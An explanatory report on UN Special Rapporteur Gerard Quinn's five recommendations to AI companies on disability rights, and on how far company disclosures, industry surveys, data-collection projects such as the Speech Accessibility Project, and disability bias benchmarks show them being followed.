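# Gerard Quinn's UN recommendations to AI companies on disability rights, and how far companies have followed them

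## Quinn's report and its five recommendations to companies

In December 2021 Gerard Quinn, the United Nations' independent expert on disability rights, made five recommendations to businesses that build or use artificial intelligence (AI). In *Rights of persons with disabilities* (Quinn, 2021), he asked companies to explain how their AI systems work, assess how those systems affect disabled people's rights, manage the risks they find, offer redress outside the courts, and build AI with better data and with disabled people involved from the start. The recommendations make up paragraph 78 of the report (UN document A/HRC/49/52). They are non-binding advice, and no court or regulator enforces them.

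Quinn is an Irish law professor whom the UN Human Rights Council appointed in October 2020 as Special Rapporteur on the rights of persons with disabilities. Special Rapporteurs are unpaid experts who report and advise on one theme or country for a three-year term, renewable once, according to the Samoa Ombudsman's *What Are Special Procedures?* (2022). Their main tools include country visits, letters to governments about alleged violations, and recommendations, according to Northeastern University School of Law's *Special Procedures*. The abstract of the *Interview with Gerard Quinn* (2022) says that a study he conducted for the UN in 2002 helped to launch the drafting of the disability treaty on which his report is based.

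For the AI report, Quinn sent out three questionnaires in autumn 2021. One went to states, one to human rights institutions, civil society and disabled people's organisations (representative bodies led by disabled people), and one to companies, trade bodies and universities that develop AI. The call, copied in Disability Rights Agenda's *Call for Inputs*, closed on 3 November and drew 35 contributions. The report doesn't break these down or name any company as a contributor, so readers can't tell from it how many AI businesses answered, if any. It cites answers from Chile and from Austria's ombudsman. Other answers came from the European Disability Forum (2021), the Swedish Disability Rights Federation (2021), Australia's ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society (2021), the US nonprofit Center for Democracy & Technology (*Comments to UN SR for Disability Report on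 Artificial Intelligence*, 2021) and the Castan Centre, part of an Australian university (*Submission to the Special Rapporteur on the rights of persons with disabilities*, 2021). None of these is a company. Quinn also relied on published research, but he didn't test any products.

In the questionnaire that the European Disability Forum answered, Quinn wrote that he expected to propose "red lines" against harmful uses. His final report does not go as far. He asks states to prohibit discriminatory uses and to consider a moratorium on the riskiest systems, such as facial and emotion recognition. He asks companies to adopt processes but does not rule out any product.

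### The treaty and the business standard

The United Nations' *Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities*, or Disability Convention, binds the states that ratify it, more than 190 of them according to a conference note by the United Nations (2025). It does not mention AI. It does not bind companies directly, but article 4 requires governments to take all appropriate measures to eliminate disability discrimination by any "private enterprise". Quinn reads this as a duty to regulate what businesses do with AI. Article 4 also requires states to consult disabled people, through their organisations, when making laws and policies that concern them.

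The Disability Convention requires both reasonable accommodation and accessibility. Reasonable accommodation is a change made for one disabled person so that they can exercise a right equally, unless it imposes a disproportionate burden. For example, an employer might let an applicant who stutters answer in writing instead of on video. Refusing such a change is discrimination under article 2. Accessibility, covered by article 9, means designing a product so that disabled people in general can use it without having to ask for changes. Quinn adds that the duty to accommodate may be anticipatory, so a company that can foresee that an AI screening tool will affect disabled applicants should think about accommodations before the first one applies.

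The standard for companies is the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in June 2011. Under these principles, states must protect human rights, companies should respect them, and victims should have a remedy. The principles apply to companies of every size and create no new obligations in international law. The commentary to principle 12 names disabled people among the groups whose rights may need particular attention.

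Respect for rights means, above all, human rights due diligence, a continuing process that principles 17 to 21 set out:

1. The company identifies the harm it may do or has done, with expert help and in "meaningful consultation" with the people at risk. A study of this kind, when it covers one product or activity, is a human rights impact assessment.
2. It acts on the findings. Someone with authority and a budget takes responsibility, the company stops harm that it causes, and it uses its influence over business partners to reduce harm that they cause.
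3. It tracks whether the response works, with indicators and with feedback from the people affected.
4. It communicates what it has done. Companies whose work poses risks of severe harm should report formally.

A company that cannot deal with every harm at once should begin with the most severe. Severity depends on scale, scope and irremediability, which roughly mean how grave the harm is, how many people it reaches and whether it can be undone. Under principle 22, a company that has caused or contributed to harm should provide a remedy or cooperate in one. A company whose product is only linked to harm done by a business partner has no such responsibility, though it should still use its influence.

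That distinction matters in AI, where the developer (the company that builds a system) is often not the deployer (the company or public body that uses it on people). A later report to the UN Human Rights Council, A/HRC/50/56, states that technology companies must anticipate harm from the use of their products, since most of it appears only in use, and that their due diligence must begin early in design and continue. In 2025, a UN working group on business and human rights also used the UN Guiding Principles as its starting point for companies that buy and deploy AI.

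Quinn ties his recommendations to this standard in paragraph 21, where he reads principles 17 to 20 as calling for impact assessments of products and services, including "all new artificial intelligence tools", in consultation with disabled people. His reading is stricter than the text of the UN Guiding Principles, which call for consultation "as appropriate" to the company's size and operations. They allow a company to consult independent experts instead where direct consultation is impossible, and to concentrate on the areas of greatest risk if its value chain is very large. They also allow for legitimate commercial confidentiality, so a company can comply without publishing its assessment, provided it can account for severe risks.

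### Four faults and an invented example

In paragraph 73, Quinn traces AI's harm to disabled people to four faults in development: poor or unrepresentative data, a lack of transparency that hides discrimination, the bypassing of reasonable accommodation, and a lack of effective remedies. Many of his examples concern hiring. Developers typically build video screening tools without testing them on disabled people, and the software may score eye contact or vocal enthusiasm, which it can misread in a disabled person. A model trained on a company's past hires will favour people who resemble them.

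The faults can combine. In a hypothetical case, a developer sells a video interview tool to a large employer, 10,000 people apply, and the tool wrongly marks down some good candidates.

| Applicants (invented figures) | Number | Wrongly marked down | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without speech impairments | 9,900 | 495 | 5% |
| With speech impairments | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| All | 10,000 | 555 | 5.55% |

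An applicant with a speech impairment is twelve times as likely as other applicants to lose out by mistake, but the overall error rate is 5.55%, close to the 5% that most applicants face. The group makes up only 1% of applicants, so even a 60% error rate barely raises the average. A random test sample of 200 people would contain about two of them, too few to reveal the difference.

### What each recommendation asks

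In point (a), on transparency, Quinn recommends that companies provide information about how their AI systems work, publish it in accessible form and align with open-source and open-data standards. He is responding to the "black box" problem. Some companies conceal how a system works to protect intellectual property, some systems are too complex for anyone to follow, and sometimes nobody keeps the data that would reveal discrimination because of data protection concerns. In the example, the developer would publish what the tool measures, on whom it tested the tool, and how often it errs for people with different impairments. The employer would tell applicants beforehand that software will score them, so someone who stutters could ask for another format. Quinn does not say whether alignment with open-source standards means releasing the code. Releasing it would hardly matter to the applicant,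 since code explains little about one rejection. Error rates by group would help more, and a company can publish those without revealing its design.

In point (b), Quinn asks companies to carry out disability-inclusive human rights impact assessments of all new AI tools, in close consultation with disabled users and disabled people's organisations. The developer in the example would recruit enough people with speech impairments to measure their error rate separately, find the 60% figure, and ask them what the software misclassifies as a lack of enthusiasm. It would then have to correct the fault as well as document it, because Quinn wants companies to "identify and rectify" harm.

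The assessment should also show a company whether its tool leaves room for reasonable accommodation. None of the five recommendations mentions accommodation by name. Quinn addresses that demand to states, in paragraph 76, so for companies it has to come from the disability rights perspective he wants in every assessment. In his discussion of employment, he suggests practical forms of accommodation such as alternative tests that carry equal weight and a parallel hiring track without algorithms. A share of all candidates would go through that track so that using it carries no stigma, but the employer would lose part of the savings for which it bought the tool.

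Point (c) is due diligence, the wider process that includes the assessment. Here Quinn writes "must" instead of "should", though the change has no legal effect. An assessment done before launch can go out of date when the software is updated or a new customer starts using it. The developer would therefore give a named manager the power to withdraw the speech score, track the error rate for applicants with speech impairments after each update, and require employers by contract to offer another format. The employer would check the error rates itself before buying the tool and again while using it.

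The measure a company tracks affects which errors it fixes first. Suppose the developer cuts the error rate for applicants without speech impairments from 5% to 4%. The overall rate drops to 4.56%, but the tool still fails 60 of the 100 applicants with speech impairments. Cutting the error rate for those 100 to 5% instead would only lower the overall rate to 5%. A team whose target is the average would therefore choose the first repair. A team that ranks harms by severity would choose the second, even though the tool initially fails more applicants without speech impairments (495) than with them (60). An applicant with a speech impairment is likely to meet the same failure at every employer that uses the tool, and a string of rejections is much harder to undo than a single one.

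In point (d), Quinn asks for "accessible and effective" non-judicial remedies, which are ways to complain and obtain redress outside the courts. These should supplement legal remedies. The UN Guiding Principles give tests for such a process: people must know about it and trust it, each stage needs an indicative time frame, the parties need fair access to information and advice, and the company should learn from the pattern of complaints. For the interview tool, this means a complaints channel that works in writing (a telephone line would repeat the original mistake), a person who reviews the interview afresh, and a deadline before the employer fills the post. If one complaint exposes the fault, the employer should also look for other applicants it affected. The developer and employer may blame each other, but an applicant should not have to settle who caused the harm before anyone reconsiders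 the application.

Remedies depend heavily on transparency. In a speech to the states parties to the Disability Convention on 13 June 2023, Quinn (2023, *Statement by Mr. Gerard Quinn*) observed that people often do not know that a machine has put them at a disadvantage, and so cannot challenge it. His 2021 report had counted only a handful of formal complaints, official investigations and legal actions over disability discrimination by AI, but that count is weak evidence of how much harm there was.

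Under the last point, (e), companies should make their data sets more representative of the diversity of disability, consult disabled people and their organisations "from the earliest moments in the business cycle", and either hire developers who have lived experience of disability or consult disabled people's organisations to gain that perspective. Companies can therefore follow the recommendation without hiring such developers. The developer in the example would collect, with consent, many more recordings of people with different speech impairments. But Quinn doubts that more data is enough. Disability is too varied to record as a yes or no, and a company has to understand how its system reaches decisions as well as what data it uses. A colleague who stutters might have asked, before anyone recorded anything, whether vocal enthusiasm predicts good work. If it doesn't, dropping the score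 would be better than collecting more recordings.

The European Disability Forum told Quinn in November 2021 that Microsoft, Facebook and Google already had initiatives to employ more disabled people, and that disabled people often worked in the teams that developed accessible technologies. Similar hiring after 2021 therefore does not by itself show that a company was following his report.

### The place of accessibility

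Quinn does not make accessibility a separate recommendation to companies, although most people would probably expect one in a UN report on disability and technology. He explains in paragraph 38 that AI does raise accessibility problems, but that his core concern is equal treatment, meaning how AI tools affect disabled people, including those who never operate them. He made the same point in 2023, distinguishing this concern from the traditional digital inclusion agenda of making existing technology more widely available.

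Accessibility still comes up in three places. The information that companies publish under point (a) and the remedies under point (d) should both be accessible. In paragraph 47, Quinn reads the Disability Convention's articles on work and accessibility together and concludes that employers must use AI tools in a way that avoids the discriminatory effects of inaccessible technology. An interview chatbot that does not work with a screen reader, the software that reads a screen aloud to blind users, would fail that requirement. But an accessible tool can still discriminate. Even with perfect captions and full keyboard control, the hypothetical interview tool would mark down 60 of the 100 applicants with speech impairments.

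### The debate of March 2022

Quinn presented the report to the Human Rights Council on 14 March 2022, according to the date on Australia's statement, DFAT's *Interactive Dialogue with the Special Rapporteur* (2022). Australia thanked him and spoke of benefits as well as risks, as did the United Kingdom's human rights ambassador, Rita French, in *UN Human Rights Council 49*. According to UN Geneva's press summary, *Human Rights Council Discusses Artificial Intelligence*, Quinn said that many business developers already worked with disabled people on their products. He called most strongly for a "collaborative space" in which companies, governments and civil society would work through the benefits and harms together, a proposal that is not in paragraph 78. He suggested that the UN's existing platforms on business and human rights could host it.

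Designers were also using AI in ways that cut short the search for reasonable accommodation, and Quinn wanted to challenge them to use it to find accommodations instead. The software in the interview example now gives a low mark to an applicant whose speech it cannot score reliably. It might instead detect the problem and offer a written interview. In the report, Quinn made a milder recommendation to states, that they explore AI tools that flag when someone needs an accommodation, subject to that person's privacy. The privacy condition is important because a tool that detects a speech impairment in order to help can also disclose it to an employer.

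According to UN Geneva, one speaker regretted that the report was far removed from millions of people who lack water and food, let alone digital technology, and thought it better to prioritise disabled people's rights in the sectors that affect their daily lives. Quinn answered that AI offered "unparalleled opportunities to leapfrog obstacles in development", could narrow the gap between town and country, and had humanitarian uses. His answer shows that AI may matter to poor countries, but the speaker had asked about priorities, and it does not show that AI should come before water. The better reply may be in the report itself, where Quinn describes AI systems that already control access to social benefits. Where a government relies on such a system, a faulty model can leave a disabled person without money for food.

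## What company disclosures show about human rights assessments and transparency

Company disclosures are a good test of whether companies have followed Quinn's point (a), on transparency, and a weaker test for points (b) and (c), on impact assessments and due diligence. In point (a), Quinn asks companies to publish, so a company that publishes nothing has not followed it. But a company can carry out a thorough impact assessment and never release it. Due diligence has four steps, and a company can do all of them in private except communicating.

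Three surveys have counted these disclosures across multiple companies. The World Benchmarking Alliance's *Tech sector progress on AI accountability threatens to stall*, published in January 2026, covers 200 of the largest technology companies. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026) covers 2,972 companies in eleven sectors, from banking to mining. Ranking Digital Rights' *The 2025 RDR Index* (2025) covers 43 services run by 14 digital platforms. The first and third surveys are not fully independent, because Ranking Digital Rights became part of the World Benchmarking Alliance in January 2024.

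### Impact assessments

None of the 200 technology companies showed that it had carried out a comprehensive human rights impact assessment of the AI it develops, buys or uses. Some had taken easier steps: 77 published AI principles (general statements of how they intend to build and use AI), 41 included human rights in those principles, and 24 explained their internal AI governance.

These figures measure what companies disclose. Under the World Benchmarking Alliance's *Methodology for the 2026 Digital Inclusion Benchmark* (2024), researchers use only public information, companies can check the draft and point to other public documents, and anything not publicly disclosed scores zero. According to Wikirate, a data platform that hosts the results, a company passes on impact assessments only if it says which tool, region or community it assessed, identifies the people affected and the risks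 to them, and shows that it consults stakeholders and keeps monitoring the system throughout its life. General human rights due diligence is not enough. These criteria are close to what Quinn asks for in points (b) and (c) together, but they do not mention disability.

Microsoft came closest to passing, with a commissioned study of the technologies it licenses to law enforcement agencies. The World Benchmarking Alliance does not say which criterion the study missed. Other companies said they carried out assessments but rarely disclosed which AI functions and groups the assessments covered, or the results.

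Earlier counts were higher. In 2023, 6 companies had carried out such assessments of their AI, and in 2024, 16 had, according to the World Benchmarking Alliance's *New data on ethical AI to ring in the Global Digital Compact* (2024).

| Companies, out of 200 | 2023 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public AI principles | 52 | 71 | 77 |
| Human rights included in the principles | 31 | 38 | 41 |
| Internal AI governance disclosed | 19 | 41 | 24 |
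| Human rights impact assessments of AI | 6 | 16 | 0 |

Stricter scoring is a better explanation for the drop of 16 in the last row than companies giving up AI assessments in little more than a year. The benchmark's earlier rules gave credit for partly meeting a criterion and the 2026 rules do not, and the World Benchmarking Alliance describes its criteria for assessments as strengthened. The Alliance's *Plugging the AI transparency gap* (2025) also calls the assessment behind the 2024 figures a pilot. The governance row fell too, from 41 to 24, and 17 companies are unlikely to have dissolved their AI ethics committees while the number with AI principles was rising. The top row also suggests a recount. Nine companies published principles for the first time in 2025, which should have raised the total from 71 to at least 80, so at least three companies must have dropped out of the count.

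Some of the fall may still be real. Ranking Digital Rights found that Meta and Microsoft had become less open about whether they assess the impact of their targeted advertising. Scoring the 16 companies' 2024 disclosures under the 2026 criteria would show how much of the fall came from the change in criteria. Without that comparison, the zero is good evidence only that none of the 200 companies publishes an assessment in enough detail for an outsider to judge it, not that companies stopped doing assessments.

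The larger survey produced a less stark result. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO found that 72% of companies reported no AI impact assessment of any kind, and that 7% reported human rights impact assessments. The summary page of their report sets out the 7% as if it were a share of the companies that do some assessment. The detailed findings show that it is a share of all 2,972. They give 11% for environmental assessments, for example, and add that about eight in nine companies do not report one, which only works if the 11% refers to the whole sample. The difference matters:

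- As a share of all companies, 7% is about 208 companies, or a quarter of the 836 that report any assessment.
- As a share of those 836, it would be only about 59 companies, or 2% of the sample.

Assessments of data protection (18%) and privacy (14%) are more common than human rights assessments. Data protection and privacy assessments would catch an interview tool that stores recordings insecurely, but they might well miss one that gives low marks to people who stutter.

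The method also differed because a large language model read the companies' reports, policies and web pages and filled in a questionnaire, recording an answer only where a document stated it explicitly. Analysts spot-checked at least 10% of the sample. Companies could correct or add to their entries, but the report credits only 14 with actively sharing their practices, so nearly all the data come from public documents. The question on assessments was whether a company has a process for them, a much easier test to meet than the World Benchmarking Alliance's. The two results are therefore compatible. About 7% of large companies say they assess the human rights impact of their AI, and no leading technology company fully documents such an assessment.

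### Due diligence after the assessment

Quinn's point (c) requires more than a study before launch. The World Benchmarking Alliance's *AI governance at a crossroads* (2026) likewise argues that one-off assessments cannot keep up with systems that change quickly.

Companies disclose much more about who oversees AI at the top than about who controls it day to day. In the survey by Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO, 40% of companies reported oversight by the board or a committee, but only 15.4% said they could trace a system's ethical impacts to a responsible person or organisation. Only 2.7% reported a formal register of their AI models, without which a company would struggle to recheck each model after an update. Even among the 836 companies that reported some kind of assessment, fewer than three in ten reported a policy to ensure that a human oversees the system.

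The Ranking Digital Rights index covers platforms whose algorithms reach billions of people. Some of the largest do not regularly assess how enforcing their own rules, or targeting advertising, affects users' freedom of expression, privacy and protection from discrimination. Only Alphabet, Google's parent company, disclosed any assessment of its advertising. This came from a civil rights audit that Google had commissioned, and Ranking Digital Rights could not tell whether it was part of a regular process. Meta last published a civil rights audit in 2020, and Microsoft last published its report on its main human rights issues in 2017. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent conducted regular assessments, but these dealt with how government rules affect expression and privacy. No company scored above 50% overall. The index's cut-off date can make a company look worse than it is. For example, X published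 a transparency report in September 2024, too late to count.

The software company SAP puts all its AI projects through a mandatory internal ethics assessment and has reviewed about 1,500 cases in recent years, according to the World Benchmarking Alliance. SAP prohibits some uses outright and declines projects that do not meet its standards. This looks like real due diligence because the reviews lead to decisions. But the Alliance's account does not include how many projects SAP declined or changed, so readers cannot tell how demanding the process is.

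Companies that buy AI have the same responsibility to respect human rights as those that build it, but they often know less about the system. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights' *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025) covers companies that deploy AI, while the UN human rights office's B-Tech project covers developers. Drawing on interviews, consultations and more than 75 written submissions, the Working Group concluded that many businesses have only begun to understand how the AI they deploy affects human rights. Only a few large companies design AI systems, so buyers have little choice. Public buyers also have little time to question a seller's claims, and the Working Group wants procurement to require disclosure. Chile already has standard tender terms that ask suppliers for bias analyses and statistical measures of fairness. If private employers asked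 for the same, the employer in the interview example could find out before buying that the tool fails 60% of applicants with speech impairments.

### Transparency and model weights

AI principles are the most common disclosure, but in point (a) Quinn asks for information about how systems work. A company can promise fairness in its principles without saying what its hiring software measures. According to the World Benchmarking Alliance, large companies including Oracle, Spotify and Uber had not published even principles by January 2026, and progress is slowing, with nine companies publishing principles for the first time in 2025, down from 19 the year before.

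Companies have made more progress on explaining their algorithms. Ranking Digital Rights found that Meta now discloses more about how it selects, recommends and ranks what people see on Facebook and Instagram, and that TikTok explains its recommendation system clearly. These are the best examples in the three surveys of companies moving towards point (a). But these disclosures describe how a system treats users in general, while someone turned down for a job or a loan by an algorithm needs to know what happened in their own case.

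Quinn also recommends aligning with open-source and open-data standards. Some developers partly follow this recommendation by releasing a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone with the weights and a powerful enough computer can run the model, but this does not show a person how an employer reached a decision.

Suppose that the interview tool gives an applicant who stutters 58 points out of 100. An employer that rejects everyone below 60 would turn her down, while one with a cut-off of 50 would invite her back, even though both used the same model weights. The weights don't show the cut-off, which version of the model the employer ran, what instructions it added, or whether a person looked at the result. The score is also hard to explain from the weights, because none of the billions of numbers is labelled "vocal enthusiasm".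 To find out whether her stutter lowered the score, an expert might edit the pauses out of her recording, run the model again and see whether the score rises. The applicant would need the recording, the right version of the model and an expert to do this.

Model weights are more useful to researchers than to individuals. With enough recordings of people with and without speech impairments, researchers could run the model on both groups and compare its error rates without the developer's help. Releasing weights can therefore expose discrimination against a group, but a short statement from the employer would help an individual more if it explained what the tool measured, her score, the cut-off and how to ask for another format. The World Benchmarking Alliance scores open-source projects and AI under separate indicators, so a company can earn credit for open-source projects without explaining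 any AI decision.

### Whether the surveys measure disability

None of the three surveys measures how a company's AI treats disabled people. The World Benchmarking Alliance comes closest, with one indicator for disability and another for AI. The disability indicator covers a commitment to accessible design, evidence of more accessible products, and workplace inclusion. The AI indicator covers principles, international frameworks, human rights, impact assessments and governance. A company could meet every item under both indicators and still sell a hiring tool that marks down people who stutter, a problem Quinn distinguished from accessibility.

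Some accessibility marks depend heavily on wording. Under the research guidance on Wikirate, "Our products or services are accessible to all" counts as a commitment to accessible design, but phrases such as "guided by" and "we promote" do not. This keeps vague promises out, but a company can earn the mark with a single confident sentence. The benchmark covers evidence separately.

Ranking Digital Rights organises its index around governance, freedom of expression and privacy. Its questions about impact assessments cover discrimination, but its findings do not single out disability. Nor do the findings of Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO, though they include a related measure of attention to diversity. Of the 447 companies that publicly say they use AI in human resources, only 7.4%, about 33, said they consult diversity and inclusion staff or follow a diversity process on AI projects.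 Such staff may know a lot about disability, but they work for the company, whereas Quinn wants companies to consult external disabled people's organisations.

On point (b), these gaps mean the surveys cannot show how many companies have consulted disabled people's organisations. The World Benchmarking Alliance would give a company that did so the same mark as one that consulted any other stakeholder.

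The Canadian company TELUS shows what this kind of consultation can achieve, although for a different group. With guidance from its Indigenous Advisory Council, which advises on AI ethics, TELUS raised the concern that AI-generated images of Indigenous people could spread stereotypes and inaccuracies, and it publicly committed not to use AI to make such images. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO took this account largely from TELUS and did not verify it. A similar standing council of disabled people would be close to what Quinn recommends.

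### Why companies publish or stay silent

Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO accept that a lack of disclosure does not prove inaction, and SAP's 1,500 reviews support this point. Companies also have reasons for disclosing little. Some, including companies whose chips make such AI possible, told investors working with the World Benchmarking Alliance that AI used by the public was not a core part of their business. One semiconductor company told ESG-AM, a Swiss investment firm, that it lacked the resources to complete the survey. A large technology company replied that it already disclosed a lot and was prioritizing upcoming legal requirements. The World Benchmarking Alliance conceded in 2024 that companies had no clear and comprehensive guidelines for assessing AI's impact on human rights.

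These reasons are strongest for a company whose AI could do little harm. Where the risks are severe, the UN Guiding Principles call for formal reporting, and a developer of hiring or surveillance software can hardly meet that standard without publishing anything. Without revealing its code, it could state which product it assessed, which groups it considered and what it changed. Failing to disclose is itself a failure of due diligence for such a company, even if its private practice is good.

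Investors have had a clearer influence on disclosure than Quinn has. In 2020, 14 of the 100 companies assessed by the World Benchmarking Alliance had public AI principles, and a year later 15 did. In 2022 the Alliance convened a coalition of investors, who approached 44 companies. Within a year and a half, 19 of these had published their first AI principles, and some companies said privately that the investors had prompted or hastened the decision. The Alliance is reporting on its own campaign, and the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 also put pressure on companies. The timing would also fit Quinn's influence, since his report appeared at about the same time, but his recommendations did not include AI principles.

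Investor pressure has worked less well on the biggest companies. By November 2025, 52 of 76 companies had responded in some way and 31 had agreed to a meeting. Of the five largest technology companies, only Microsoft was actively engaging at that point.

Quinn's report has had a more visible influence within the UN. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights lists it among the earlier UN work that its 2025 report draws on. His recommendations could therefore reach companies through later UN guidance that does not name him, which would make his influence harder to trace.

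## What studies of AI development and products show about inclusive design

Company reports seldom cover point (e), on using representative data and involving disabled people from the start. Better evidence comes from people who build AI, projects that collect disabled people's data, and tests of finished products.

### Inside one company's teams

*Accessibility People, You Go Work on That Thing of Yours over There* (Moharana, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) is based on interviews with 25 people who work on generative AI (software that produces text, images or speech) at one large technology company. The paper doesn't name the company, but all six authors worked there and five list Google as their affiliation. The interviewees included data scientists, product managers, safety analysts and user researchers, and each spent an hour describing up to three projects. Twelve had worked on accessibility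 before, and seven identified as disabled.

Disability went unaddressed at several stages, usually without anyone deciding to exclude it. One data scientist had some unintelligible speech recordings. A colleague thought they probably came from people with speech disabilities, but nobody could confirm this or had a plan for such data, so the data scientist left them out of the analysis. Omitting speakers a system can't understand makes the system look better than it is.

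One analyst said teams looked at gender, race and religion in safety testing but never focused on disability. A researcher who suggested adding disability found that partner teams usually ignored or rejected the idea, sometimes citing a lack of resources.

Teams also had trouble including disabled people in user research. One manager's team aimed for 10% disabled participants, so a study of 20 people would include only two to represent every kind of disability. The company's standard screening form had only three questions about disability. When an image generator produced distorted pictures of people with limb differences, the team working on it could not find a suitable group to consult, even among the company's own staff. Another team wanted to study employees who used assistive technology, but approval took so long that the team moved on to other priorities.

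Even when someone noticed a fault, it was often unclear who was responsible for it. The company had one set of guidelines for accessibility, written mainly for conventional screens and apps, and another for "responsible AI", which covered harmful output. One model responded to requests for a disabled person with an angry old man in a wheelchair. This seemed to fall under responsible AI, but those reviewers concentrated on race and gender, and the company had no general process for settling such cases. When a product combined one team's model with another team's app, it was even harder to decide who should pay for a fix. Layoffs and reorganisations also removed some of the experts that teams used to consult.

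Sometimes the two sets of rules conflicted. One team was building a tool to describe images to blind people, but a safety filter blocked descriptions of sexual content. A safety analyst objected that sighted users could already see those images, so the filter gave blind users less access than everyone else.

Several efforts worked. A design manager added accessibility to a new product's requirements, found engineers and testers, and pestered colleagues for six months until the company created a formal role. Employees volunteered to test models from a disability perspective. A network of disabled staff collected feedback and pressed for accessibility goals across the company. Executives were more interested when a feature might also appeal to other customers, as pavement ramps built for wheelchairs also help people with prams. Wider appeal is a good argument for captions, but a much weaker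 one for changes that help only a small group, such as removing a hiring score that penalises people who stutter.

These successes came from persistent employees and commercial interest, so they are poor evidence that Quinn's report changed anything. Interviews can show that disability gets lost in these ways, and how, but not how often. Moharana and colleagues usually spoke to one person per team and could not check that person's account against a colleague's. They also advertised in the company's accessibility discussion groups, which probably attracted people with complaints. Measuring how common the problem is would require counting how many of the company's AI products were tested with disabled people before launch.

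### Accessibility and technical standards

Teams also missed basic accessibility problems. One voice product lacked the captions that the company's own rules required, and the omission surprised its team. A safety analyst admitted that reviewers of some launches had not asked whether the product worked with a screen reader. Teams should have caught both problems with existing checklists, so the cause was a shortage of staff and time more than a lack of standards.

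AI output is harder to check. Moharana and colleagues point out that the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, the best-known technical standard, do not yet cover what a model generates. A chatbot's buttons and text box could meet every guideline even if its answers ran to several pages with erratic formatting, which can overwhelm someone with a cognitive disability. The guidelines also do not help developers address stereotypes in the answers. Canada's standard on accessible and equitable AI covers access and fair treatment in one document, whereas the company in the interviews reviewed them in two separate processes.

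### Collecting disabled people's data

The Speech Accessibility Project comes closest to the data collection that Quinn recommends. The University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign runs it with support from Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft. It records people with speech that software often fails to recognise correctly. In its first phases, nearly 15 partner organisations connected it with 4,500 potential participants, of whom nearly 2,000 enrolled (Speech Accessibility Project, 2026). It is now recruiting people who stutter and people who are deaf or hard of hearing.

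The Speech Accessibility Project recruited people who had had a stroke or who had Parkinson's disease, Down syndrome, cerebral palsy or ALS (a disease of the nerves that control movement). According to its *Frequently asked questions* from that time, participants received $180 in Amazon vouchers for 600 recordings, or 30 cents each, and a caregiver who helped could receive up to $90. Disability organisations helped develop the prompts and reviewed the consent process. The university controls the recordings, removes identifying details and shares the data with the sponsors and with other researchers and companies that sign its agreement, which allows commercial use.

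Training on the recordings has reduced speech recognition errors. *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* (Zheng, Phukon and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that used about 415 hours of speech from 524 people. The largest comparable English collection before it held 22 hours from 16 speakers. Entrants competed on word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words spoken. OpenAI's Whisper model, with no extra training, had an error rate of 17.82% in the final test. The winning system, an existing model trained further on the project's recordings, cut this to 8.11%, or about ten fewer errors per 100 words. None of the test speakers were in its training data.

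Ten of the 22 teams failed to beat Whisper, so having the data did not guarantee a better system. Because the competition included no speakers without impairments, its results can't show how much of the gap between speakers with and without impairments remains. Between 2008 and 2023, the lowest error rates had fallen threefold for people with dysarthria (unclear speech caused by poor muscle control) and fivefold for people without it. The sponsors have promised to use the recordings in their products, but the competition did not test those products.

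Be My Eyes, a company whose app lets blind people show a sighted volunteer what is in front of their phone, announced in July 2024 that it would offer videos of these calls to organisations training AI (Be My Eyes, 2024). It had more than 650,000 blind users at the time. Microsoft agreed to use the videos that October, and Meta in February 2026. In *Disability data* (2024), Microsoft said its researchers had found that AI recognised disability-related objects, such as braille devices, about 30% less accurately than other objects. Neither company reported results from the new data when it announced its agreement. Repeating Microsoft's test on a model trained with the videos would show whether they closed the gap.

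The blind members of Be My Eyes' board have the final say over data and AI training. This gives disabled people more formal power than the speech project, but individual users have less say. The company may share users' videos unless they opt out, which in 2024 meant sending an email, and it has not announced any payment to them. Users who opt out keep the full service, and opting out covers both past and future videos. Be My Eyes also bans marketing uses and requires its partners to delete the videos after training, though deleting a video does not remove what a model has already learned from it.

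Consultation with blind people has also directly influenced a product, according to OpenAI's partner Be My Eyes. It says that 19,000 blind testers took part in work on OpenAI's models in 2023, and that their feedback persuaded OpenAI to allow fuller descriptions of faces.

None of these projects credits Quinn. The speech project's sponsors cite longstanding commitments to accessibility, and Be My Eyes announced its data plan on the anniversary of the Americans with Disabilities Act.

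### Useful aids and unfair models

A company can do well at aids that disabled people choose to use, such as speech recognition and image description, and still build general AI that treats disabled people badly. Meta is an example. The chief executive of the app Be My Eyes said that Meta's smart glasses had "changed the game" for blind consumers (Be My Eyes, 2026). But *DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026) found harm in 47% of the answers that Meta's general language model, Llama 4 Maverick, gave to prompts about vision impairments. Meta had released that model before it agreed to use Be My Eyes' videos.

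DisaBench is also one of the best examples of inclusive design in testing. The Microsoft team behind it held five workshops with more than 100 disabled people. Disabled contributors could veto any category of harm they did not recognise. The team put 175 prompts to three models, and four people with experience of disability judged the answers without knowing which model had produced them. After a fifth person settled disagreements, 23.6% of the 525 answers counted as harmful. Ordinary questions, which made no attempt to provoke the model, produced harmful answers 13.9% of the time. When asked how a blind person could cook an egg, one model suggested touching the hot pan.

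Two automated filters caught only 1% and 2% of the harmful answers. The two people assigned to each answer disagreed about 27% of the time, which the headline figure does not show. Counting only the answers on which they agreed, the harm rate was 17.5%. The exercise meets point (e) only in part, because the workshop participants came through a network of disabled employees rather than outside organisations, and they shaped a test of models that were already finished.

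In hiring, the measured penalty for disclosing a disability depends heavily on how researchers test for it. In *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias*, Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025) gave five small language models three applicants who differed only in their answer to a question about disability. All five models most often chose the applicant who reported no disability, even over the one who declined to answer. But because the applicants were otherwise identical, even a slight preference could have decided every choice.

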